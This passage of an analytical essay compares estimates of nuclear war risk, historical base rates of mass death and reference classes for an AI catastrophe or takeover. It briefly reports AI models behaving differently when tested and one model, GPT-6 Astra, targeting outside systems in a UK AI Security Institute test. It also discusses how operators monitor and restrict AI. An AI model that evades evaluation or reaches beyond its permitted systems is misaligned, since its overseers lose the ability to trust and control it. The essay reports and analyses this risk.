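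These answers deserve more weight than a figure from an interview because the median expert spent about seven and a half hours on the two questionnaires. But the team emailed 514 specialists directly and 110 completed the first questionnaire, so people with a strong interest in the subject may be over-represented. Very few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would begin. The researchers have since turned the work into an article, *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which keeps the threshold of ten million deaths and was the subject of a Harvard Kennedy School seminar in October 2025.

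If every hazard stayed constant for a century, the estimates would compare as follows:

| Estimate | Event | Yearly hazard | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, Cuba model | full-scale war from a Cuban crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Hellman, power of ten | major nuclear war | about 1% | 63% |
| Rodriguez | any nuclear war | 1.1% | 67% |
| Rodriguez | US–Russia nuclear war | 0.38% | 32% |
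| Gross | nuclear war | 2% | 87% |
| Lloyd's, in ajj | main US, Russian and Chinese cities destroyed | 0.11% | 10% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | ten million deaths | 0.25% | 22% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | ten million deaths | 0.05% | 5% |

The estimates differ partly because they define the event differently. A war that kills a hundred thousand people counts toward Rodriguez's 1.1% but not toward the survey's estimates. Definitions cannot explain why Hellman gives 1% for a major nuclear war while the superforecasters give 0.05% for a war that could be much smaller. They disagree about how well deterrence works. The more worried survey participants pointed to wars involving nuclear powers and to weakening treaties, while the less worried pointed to the long success of deterrence and to leaders' interest in staying alive.

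### Whether the hazard stays constant

Hellman uses a constant hazard because nobody can say when the next very dangerous month will come, though he thinks the hazard has varied in the past. In his 2021 chapter, he estimates that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years, which would make it about eighty times as dangerous as an average month.

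This defence is sound against one kind of variation. Suppose each year has a 2% chance of a crisis, and a crisis has a 30% chance of ending in war. Most years then carry no risk, and a few carry a 30% risk. A forecaster who cannot tell in advance which years will have a crisis still faces a 0.6% risk each year, and the cumulative-risk formula correctly gives 45% for the century.

The defence fails if the yearly risk changes over time. Someone who projected RAND's 10% a year forward from 1953 would have put the chance of war by 1990 at 98%. Suppose instead, roughly as the official figures suggest, that the risk was 10% a year for five years, 1% a year through the 1960s and 1970s, and 0.1% a year through the 1980s. The chance of war over the whole period is then about 52%, and over the first five years alone it is 41%. Extending RAND's figure for decades would have been badly misleading even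 if it was right when RAND produced it.

Uncertainty about the size of a constant yearly risk lowers the long-run figure here too, even when neither candidate rate is zero. A forecaster who gives equal odds to 2% a year, Gross's figure, and 0.02%, the bottom of Hellman's range, would calculate a risk of about 44% over a century. Using the average of the two rates, 1.01%, for every year would give about 64%.

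The higher figure is wrong because it ignores what she would learn from peaceful years. A year without war is a little more likely if the hazard is low. After fifty peaceful years, she should have lowered the probability of the 2% hazard from 50% to about 27%, and her estimate of the risk in the following year from 1.01% to 0.55%. After a hundred, her estimate for the next year would be 0.26%.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk can greatly lengthen the time before a nuclear war becomes near-certain. If the yearly risk is known to be 1.01%, the chance of a war reaches 95% in about 300 years. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.02%, which also averages 1.01%, reaching 95% takes about 11,500 years, because a world with the lower risk can go for millennia without a war. War is still near-certain eventually, but "default" is a rather strange word for something that could take so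 long.

Allowing for uncertainty can also raise the estimate of long-run risk. Our forecaster might split the difference and use 0.2%, which is ten times the low hazard and a tenth of the high one. That would give her a risk of 18% for the century, when the correct figure is 44%. Survey medians can also understate the risk, because a median is unaffected by how high the most worried respondents' estimates are.

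### What could raise or lower the hazard

The Ukraine war persuaded Hellman that the hazard had risen sharply. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he wrote that the world used to play Russian roulette once every fifteen years and was now playing once a year while the war continued. With one bullet in six chambers, the yearly risk rises from about 1.2% to about 17%. The chance of surviving four years at 17% is nearly one half, so the absence of nuclear use since then is only weak evidence against him. But the experts in the 2024 survey, who answered in the third year of the war, put the risk over the next two decades combined far below 17%, though they were estimating the risk of a war that kills ten million.

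Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events would change the risk. The median expert gave China a 25% chance of invading Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. If someone held both views and the median forecast of 5%, half of that 5% would come from futures in which China invades. The experts thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but gave such fighting only a 5% chance. Summits between adversaries, a North Korean nuclear test and even an accidental detonation made no difference to the median forecast.

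Arms control has weakened. New START, which limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. The Republic of Agora (2025) had warned that this would leave the two countries without any nuclear arms reduction treaty. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, which Salon (2026) describes as the closest ever, though the clock is symbolic and its setting can't be converted into a yearly probability. Gross adds that there are now nine nuclear powers, three of them very large, and that agreements among three are much harder to reach than between two.

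The added hazard from losing a treaty is harder to estimate. Specialists disagree even about whether some reforms would raise or lower the risk. Hellman notes that Perry wants to end the president's sole authority to launch, forbid launching on warning of attack alone and retire land-based missiles, while other national security experts think such changes would make war more likely. New technology could also raise or lower the risk. Rodriguez found that better early-warning systems should cause fewer false alarms, but that digital systems are more exposed to cyberattack. Gross worries that a military with twenty minutes to decide on a launch will be tempted to leave the decision to AI. The three laureates call for new arms control talks and for people to keep meaningful control of nuclear weapons, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' (2026) summary of their appeal.

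The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that a secure crisis communications network linking all the nuclear powers would cut the risk by 25%. Reviews in which each country looks for ways its weapons could go off by mistake or misjudgement would cut it by 20%. Six policies together, including a test ban and limits on AI in nuclear command systems, would halve it, while the superforecasters put the reduction at 42%. But the experts saw only a 15% chance that governments would act on the communications network within three years, and the same for the reviews. They thought a $500 million campaign would raise those chances to 25% for the network and 30% for the reviews.

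Halving the experts' hazard once would lower the risk for the century from 22% to about 12%, but the risk would keep accumulating, and McNamara's conclusion would still hold eventually unless the hazard kept falling. If the hazard started at the experts' 0.25% a year and halved every 25 years, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would never exceed about 9%, however long people kept the weapons. If it started at Gross's 2% and fell at the same rate, the chance of nuclear war would still be about even.

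## The view that catastrophe belongs in the tail until evidence moves it

Nobody can directly measure the yearly hazard of nuclear war or the goals of a future superintelligence. Sceptics prefer to begin with what has already happened, assign catastrophe a low probability, and raise it only when they find evidence specific to the case. They start low mainly because events that kill a large share of humanity have been very rare, killing most people is physically hard, societies tend to adapt when change comes slowly, and long chains of theoretical reasoning have been a poor guide to the future.

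### Counting past catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, measured how rare catastrophes have been. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen killed at least 1% in less than a decade, and the list in his *Base Rates for Catastrophe* shows that all were famines, epidemics or wars. Eleven of the seventeen have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

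| Share of humanity killed within a decade | Yearly rate | Risk over 100 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.1% | 8% | over 99% |
| at least 1% | 2% | 87% |
| at least 10% | 0.2% | 18% |

The estimate in the 10% row is the least certain. Only two events on the list were that deadly, the Plague of Justinian (14.9%) and the Black Death (27.2%), and both came before 1500. Steinhardt got his 0.2% from a fitted curve on which an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as frequent. Counting the two plagues over two thousand years would instead give about 0.1%. Even at 0.2% a year, there was a 35% chance of seeing no such event since 1500, so the absence of one doesn't settle which estimate is right.

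Steinhardt answers the objection that technology has made the past irrelevant by arguing that people have developed a great many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. He concludes that the mere presence of technology cannot raise the risk far above the base rate. His list offers some support, since by his figures the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 4.6% of humanity, a larger share than the 3.1% who died in the Second World War. He warns, though, that many historical numbers are guesswork. But most inventions never had any way of killing 1% of humanity, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about an invention that might.

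Steinhardt looks for features that a new technology shares with past causes of mass death. Those causes either began on a huge scale, like a change of climate, or could grow to one. Plagues grew by copying themselves, and armies by coordinating. AI can copy itself, and developers can probably train it to coordinate in very large groups. Steinhardt therefore starts with a 5% base rate for losing a tenth of humanity over 25 years and adds ten percentage points for AI, which brings the total risk to about 15%.

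### The difficulty of killing nearly everyone

Steinhardt also examined why most threats to a species fail to wipe it out. Prey evolve defences, and predators starve when prey become scarce. A disease that kills too many of its hosts runs out of hosts to infect. People have further advantages, since they live on every continent, eat almost anything and can isolate themselves when they learn of an epidemic.

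The last members of a population must be much harder to kill than the first. If Steinhardt's curve held all the way up, an event that killed everyone would happen about once in 5,000 years, which implies about forty such events in the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. The curve must therefore fall steeply at some death toll above that of the Black Death, but nobody knows how steeply. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* reports an earlier analysis, based on war deaths from 1816 to 2014, that gave astronomically low yearly odds of a war causing extinction. That estimate depends on extrapolating far beyond the deadliest war in the data, and only one of the wars involved nuclear weapons.

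There are exceptions, and humans caused many of them. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, 79% of the mammal species weighing over a tonne died out. The review that Steinhardt follows attributes much of this to human hunting, with climate change contributing. Hunters could hunt one species to extinction because they had others to eat. Losses were lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people and 5% of larger mammals died out. In Australasia, where animals had not evolved alongside people, the figure was 67%.

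The physical difficulty of killing everyone therefore gives good protection against a germ that needs living hosts, but less against something adaptable that doesn't need people. Today's AI systems still need people to build their chips and keep the power on, which is a reason for confidence, but one that will weaken if machines take over that work. The difficulty of killing everyone offers no protection against the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because that could happen without anyone dying.

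### Slow adoption and time for control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known structural case for starting with a low probability of AI catastrophe. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new AI method has little effect until somebody builds a product with it, people change their habits to use it and organisations rearrange their work around it, and each stage takes time. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. The gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

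Caution slows development further where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not let them learn by crashing.

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption makes AI safer because they expect harm to come mainly from deployment. An organisation will try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Operators can also monitor a system, restrict its access and install automatic cut-outs, as they do with other hazardous machinery. Competition may tempt companies to skip these precautions, but doing so has hurt some of them. Cruise, a self-driving car company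 with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

The two authors describe this as their median outcome but do not assign it a probability. Someone could agree that slow adoption is the most likely future and still see a 10% chance of disaster. They also exclude military AI from the analysis, although armed forces may have the strongest reasons to adopt it quickly.

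They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning one that further research might show to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. This is a good argument for more research, but it doesn't make the risk small in the meantime, since 2% was a reasonable estimate until the measurements came in. An asteroid also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, while AI models sometimes behave differently when they are being tested.

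### What their later writing changes

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. A single breakthrough should therefore not make readers more sceptical of their view. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones.

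Two months later they joined their main opponents, who had written the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that, on the current trajectory, AI systems would remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had called deception "a mere engineering problem". That is compatible with the joint statement only if controls outside the model are good enough to catch the misalignment that evaluations miss.

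The most important clarification of this view, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), is that slow adoption does not protect anyone from deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Safety from misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. A would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get. But the paper does not expect the transition to be "smooth by default". Its optimism about misuse depends on an adequate response, and it says governments have so far done too little.

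The adoption evidence from 2026 mostly supports their view. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted their reply, agreed that the American economy still looked normal, with average growth and unemployment below 5%, though he was much more worried about misuse. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

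The evidence on control is more mixed. A believer in normal technology can point out that clearer instructions almost stopped GPT-6 Astra from targeting outside systems in the UK AI Security Institute's test. But the model was widely released and had undergone extensive safety testing, so earlier tests screen out such behavior less reliably than the paperclip example suggests.

### Distrust of long arguments

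Steinhardt thinks stories are better for conveying a danger than for predicting one. Most are too specific to be probable, and they follow short, simple chains of causes, whereas real catastrophes usually have several causes at once. According to the leading account of the Black Death, for example, a changing climate drove rodents into populated parts of Asia, and famine had weakened Europeans before the plague arrived.

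Narayanan and Kapoor are similarly suspicious of numerical forecasts. An insurer can price a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so their figures are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a five-year forecast made in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he got even the direction of its social effects wrong, as he has accepted.

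That is a single forecaster, but the pattern is plausible, because people react to a technology in ways that nobody can predict from its design. It is also a problem for the sceptics, because their claim that institutions will adapt in time is a social prediction. The objection to numerical forecasts applies to low figures too, so Narayanan and Kapoor offer none. Their default, that AI will follow familiar patterns of adoption unless specific evidence shows otherwise, is a presumption rather than an estimate.

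### The nuclear counterpart

The political scientist John Mueller takes a similar view of nuclear weapons in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He argues that people have exaggerated both the weapons' effects and their influence on history. He thinks they weren't needed to prevent a third world war, because the leaders of the main powers remembered the second, were broadly content with what they held and had no wish to fight again. He also argues that most governments have never wanted the bomb, since it is expensive and of little use to them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later there are nine.

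Mueller is just as doubtful about nuclear terrorism. He lists about twenty tasks that a group would have to complete, from obtaining the material to setting off the device. If the group had a 50% chance of completing each of twenty tasks, its chance of completing them all would be about one in a million. This argument is itself a long chain of theoretical reasoning, and the result depends heavily on the guess of 50%. If the chance were 80% for each task, the overall chance would be over 1%.

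Defenders of stable deterrence are also reassuring, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, argued that the weapons keep the peace because they make it so obvious how destructive a war would be. An attacker in a conventional war can hope to win with few losses, but one facing nuclear forces that would survive a first strike has to consider losing its cities, and even a small chance of that is enough to deter it. If a government thinks the loss would be a thousand times as bad as the prize is good, it should hold back whenever it sees more than about one chance in a thousand of retaliation.

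If either man is right, a deliberate nuclear war between major powers is very unlikely. If Mueller is right, it would remain unlikely even if deterrence weakened. His argument has looked less secure since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which showed that a major power's leader may be far from content with its borders. Even so, Russia and NATO have avoided fighting each other directly. Both arguments concern what leaders choose, so they are much less reassuring about a false alarm or an officer acting on bad information, which are the routes to war that worry Hellman most.

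### When the mechanism changes

Critics reply that a base rate reflects the mechanisms that produced the record and may reveal little about a new mechanism. The record in 1944 accurately showed that no single bomb had ever destroyed a city, but it was useless for predicting what one aircraft could do by the end of the following summer.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) applies this to Narayanan and Kapoor, objecting that they conclude AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. Even a very unusual technology has to start somewhere, so its early effects could be gradual too. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team disputes the speed limits and objects to labelling a risk speculative and then giving it low priority.

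The reply correctly shows that the base rate is not an upper limit, but it doesn't show that the probability is high. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI brings a mechanism absent from the historical record, and that this mechanism would give even odds of a catastrophe within 25 years. If we otherwise keep Steinhardt's 5%, the total is 14%, close to his own figure. If the new mechanism is 60% likely, the total is 32%. A sceptic who wants to stay near 5% has to be almost certain that AI brings no such mechanism, and the rarity of past catastrophes cannot provide that certainty.

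### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor have named several developments that would count against their view. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also said they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and that the pace of adoption would be a key measure. In the joint statement they accepted that their view would have failed if *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, was built and deployed within a decade. In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and explained why he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement.

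Both sides in the joint statement expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that expectation has already failed. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This is stronger evidence against the timetable than against the theory of slow adoption. Mathematicians can prove a theorem without a factory, patients or a regulator's approval, so mathematics is the kind of field in which Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits should matter least.

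Faster AI research bears more directly on their thesis. The evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is well short of systems improving themselves without people, but it moves towards the development that Narayanan and Kapoor said would make them more likely to be wrong.

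Steinhardt would want to know whether technological disasters are becoming more frequent, even if they are still too small to appear in his data, and whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction. For nuclear weapons, Waltz required that some deterrent forces be able to survive an attack, that they not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and that nobody be able to set them off by accident or without authority. Better submarine tracking would threaten the first condition. The second is already in doubt, since Perry and others are still trying to persuade the United States to rule out launching on warning alone.

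Some of this evidence could arrive in time to act on, such as a rise in smaller disasters or a change in how quickly hospitals and banks hand decisions to AI. The deployment of strong AGI is a much less useful test, because if the pessimists are right about what such a system would do, the sceptics would learn of their mistake too late to correct it.

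## Which past cases count as comparable

Steinhardt takes his 5% starting figure from a list of past mass deaths. If he had used a list of the large animals that died out after humans arrived, he might have started at 50% or more, and a list of asteroid impacts would have put him close to zero. An AI catastrophe resembles the cases on each list in some ways, so anyone who forecasts from past cases has to decide which resemblances matter.

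### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and the same outcome may be common in some of them and rare in others. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) takes up Alan Hájek's 2007 example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Suppose that 85% of Englishmen his age live to 61, but only 40% of people with tuberculosis do. Both figures may be accurate, but Smith belongs to both groups, and they give different estimates of his chance of living to 61.

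Smith is naturally compared with other fifty-year-old Englishmen who have tuberculosis, but that class can be narrowed further, for example to those who smoke or whose fathers died young. Each step makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer to count, until only Smith remains.

Hájek thinks Smith has no single true probability of reaching 61, only a probability given some description of him. Even if he is right, an insurer still has to choose a description. The 2026 paper adds that two mortality tables can give different rates for the same group, so even a fixed description doesn't determine the probability.

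The paper denies that this is really a problem. It recommends choosing a method that is *calibrated* on the cases one cares about, meaning that the number of events it predicts matches the number that happen. An insurer with ten thousand customers can check this. If she predicts 300 deaths and about 300 customers die, her method is good enough for setting premiums, whatever happens to Smith. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* also argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, but that purely statistical tools cannot remove it for a single case. Human extinction is a single case, and the 2026 paper accepts that someone who makes only a few high-stakes decisions can't count on calibration.

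In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of how well past cases predict new ones. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. With car accidents, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. Forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whose example they use, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction from AI so far along the spectrum that they think it has no usable class of comparable cases.

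### Five classes for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes that the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong to, and used each to estimate the chance of human extinction over fifty years. He weighted the estimates within each class by how informative he found them.

| Class | What he counted | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
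|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | species that died out after a more capable animal arrived | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Threatening inventions | inventions that might have seemed able to end humanity | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | faults in cars, drugs and meat | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems to date | deaths in reported incidents, extrapolated to eight billion | 0–0.5% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
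| Known extinction threats | asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0–0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly dominant species, a comparison people have long used to explain the danger from AI. Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff found that about half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out soon after humans arrived, as did 67% of their genera, the broader groups that contain those species.

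He then considers that humans may be exceptional. There are eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows only humans have caused widespread extinctions, so he divides the 50% by eight to get 6.25% for an average great ape. Dividing by all 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He also includes mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters made no difference.

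Dividing by eight counts gorillas and orangutans as cases where a clever new species might have wiped out others and didn't. That is reasonable for estimating how often clever newcomers are dangerous, but the pessimists are worried about a system far more capable than anything around it, and gorillas were never in that position. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the exceptional species is also the most intelligent one, so the 50% figure, before the division, may be the better guide to what happens if AI becomes that dominant, but it can't be used to estimate whether AI will.

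Using a fifty-year period requires another guess, about how fast AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would work at the same pace, in which case the human record implies practically no extinctions within fifty years. He gives the other half to the assumption that the pace depends on how much computing the AI can do, in which case all of the damage could happen in that time.

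For inventions, he looked for past technologies that an observer might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, so he applies Jeffreys's prior to a record without a disaster, and the estimate then depends on how many inventions he counts. Grouping them into nine categories gives 5%, counting about eighty separately gives 0.6%, and another definition, which includes about seven, gives 6.3%. The historical record is the same each time, so the tenfold difference comes from decisions that physics can't settle, such as whether to count the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb as one invention or two.

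A list of only nine categories can't rule out much, either. If each had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving them all. Freitas-Groff expects his figures for inventions to be too high, because they leave out all other evidence about how hard it is to kill everyone.

The known extinction threats give far lower figures. Most of these are calculated from physical or statistical models, since none of the threats has ever caused human extinction. The highest figure, 0.056%, is for bioterrorism. Freitas-Groff thinks this class of threats probably understates the risk from AI, because an AI system with goals might look for survivors, unlike an asteroid.

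He puts little trust in the other two classes. For product defects, the rates range from 58.5%, the share of car models that makers recall within fifty years, to about one in five billion, the chance of dying from contaminated meat. The top of that range is not very credible as an estimate, because a recall for a fault such as a bad door latch has little in common with the end of humanity.

His figures for AI systems come from an incident database with at most a few dozen cases in which AI had killed someone. To estimate the chance of eight billion deaths from these cases, he had to assume a shape for the distribution of deaths. The annual chance is zero with a normal distribution and as high as one in 10,000 with a heavy-tailed one, in which extreme events become rarer only slowly as their size grows. His summary gives 0.1% as the top of this range, but that is his highest annual estimate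 added up over ten years, and over fifty years it would be about 0.5%. No distribution he tried passed his tests of fit. The data also end in 2023, when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

### From one in 10,000 to one in six

Freitas-Groff's overall estimate of the probability of extinction over fifty years is 3.75% using arithmetic means and 0.03% using geometric means. Both summarise the same figures, but the first is more than a hundred times the second.

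Three of his megafauna estimates show why. The arithmetic mean of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is about 19%, and the 50% accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the sum. He calculates the geometric mean from the odds against extinction, which are 1 to 1, 15 to 1 and 899 to 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives about 24 to 1, or a probability of 4%. If the smallest estimate were a thousand times smaller, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.4%. A single tiny estimate can therefore greatly lower a geometric mean, and a zero would make it zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest figure. He left the zeros in for the arithmetic mean, which is why the geometric mean for AI systems came out higher.

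Whether to use the arithmetic or the geometric mean depends on what the figures represent. If a forecaster thinks the three figures are equally likely to be the true risk, her probability has to be their arithmetic mean, 19%, because she gives a one in three chance to the risk being 50%. A geometric mean makes more sense when the figures are rough measurements of a single quantity, each wrong by some unknown factor. Rival reference classes look more like competing hypotheses than repeated measurements, so the arithmetic mean seems better here, though the result then depends heavily on how likely the most alarming class is to be the right one.

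Freitas-Groff puts the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six, depending on how the classes are interpreted and combined. He concludes that concern about AI doesn't depend on multiplying a minuscule probability by an enormous loss, but that most of the classes don't support a probability of extinction above one half. Only the human effect on megafauna gives a figure that high. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not must therefore rely on that comparison or have strong evidence about how AI in particular works.

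His figures for AI control are much higher. He estimates that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people, with means of 16% and 26%. These figures are higher partly because history contains many takeovers and transformations but no human extinctions. Humans use about half of the world's habitable land, by one of the measures he includes, and government spending is 44% of GDP in the United States. But these figures are mostly shares, and a 20% share of resources is different from a 20% chance of a takeover. People might also still direct the AI that manages those resources. The shares also depend on the measure, since humans and their domestic animals make up only 0.016% of the weight of living things.

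The results suggest that a forecaster who asks only about extinction will miss most of the historical evidence relevant to AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how people could lose control, the history of states and companies is a more relevant comparison than the history of asteroids.

### Counting uses of nuclear weapons

Forecasters disagree about how many past events are relevant to estimating the risk of nuclear war, even though governments have had nuclear weapons for more than eighty years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate several catastrophic risks, including the risk that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The most common count of past cases was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or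 two in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as a single event. Another group excluded the Second World War as an outlier and so also counted zero. One team said that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since then, so the record is now 81 years long. The counts imply these yearly rates:

| Uses counted | Simple rate | Rate with Jeffreys's prior |
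|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.6% |
| one | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| two | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The chance of another nuclear use passes 50% after 56 years at the simple rate for one past use, and after 28 years at the rate for two. On either count, if the rate holds, another use within a lifetime is more likely than not.

Counting the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one use of nuclear weapons is easier to defend than counting them as two, because they took place three days apart in the same war. Nuclear attacks have therefore occurred in only one year out of 81. Rodriguez's figure of 1.4% also counts the two bombings as one use.

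The forecasters who counted zero catastrophes were partly answering a different question from those who start with uses of nuclear weapons, who must also estimate how often a use would grow into a global catastrophe. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than a thousand people in a single event by 2030, and a 0.5% chance of a global catastrophe from nuclear weapons by then. If one use in eight led to a global catastrophe, as those medians suggest, a 1.2% annual rate of use would imply a risk of about 0.15% a year, or 14% over a century. Counting zero catastrophes and applying Jeffreys's prior gives a starting estimate of 0.6% a year, four times as high. A count of zero can therefore produce a higher forecast, even though it sounds more reassuring, because the record contains no catastrophes from which to estimate a rate and the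 forecast depends on the prior.

It is reasonable to treat 1945 differently because the United States didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation. But a forecaster who counts only nuclear uses outside a world war also has to estimate the chance of another world war, and of nuclear use during it, and add that risk to her forecast.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

Researchers largely agree on which past cases are comparable to natural pandemics. They count past epidemics, as Steinhardt did, and argue mainly about the death tolls and how many deaths an outbreak must cause to qualify. Medicine and air travel have changed a great deal, but new influenza viruses still arise in much the same way, by spreading from animals to people and adapting to humans.

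An engineered pandemic has no obvious class of comparable past cases. We could compare it with bioterrorist attacks, wartime biological attacks, laboratory accidents or natural pandemics. Freitas-Groff adapted estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for his list of extinction threats. They found about one bioterrorist attack a year, and he counted six wartime biological attacks in two hundred years. If deaths per attack follow a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that an attack kills eight billion people is about one in 90,000 for a terrorist attack and one in 11,500 for a wartime one. Multiplying these chances by the frequency of each kind of attack gives a yearly extinction risk of about one in 90,000 from terrorism and one in 380,000 from war.

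Both figures extrapolate from small attacks to the death of everyone, but it is doubtful that small attacks are comparable to one that could kill everyone. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so even a successful anthrax attack cannot start a pandemic. An engineered virus would spread like a natural pandemic, but its designers might have made it deadlier than natural selection would allow. Another set of estimates that Freitas-Groff cites puts the yearly chance of extinction or an unrecoverable collapse at one in 100 million for a global pandemic and one in a million for synthetic biology. The higher figure reflects a judgement about what designers could do, since no past case shows it.

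### Reference class tennis

If each side can choose its own reference class, each may end up with the opinion it started with. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". *The Outside View isn't magic* describes the two sides arguing over whether some example belongs in the class, which delays the forecast.

People who disagree about AI compare it with such different past cases that, whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled theirs. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero and argues that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes a commenter who grouped the idea of an intelligence explosion with other beliefs that a new world is coming, all of which had supposedly failed. The economist Robin Hanson preferred to compare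 it with the great accelerations in growth that came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and projected that the next one would double the economy every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a comparison, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design.

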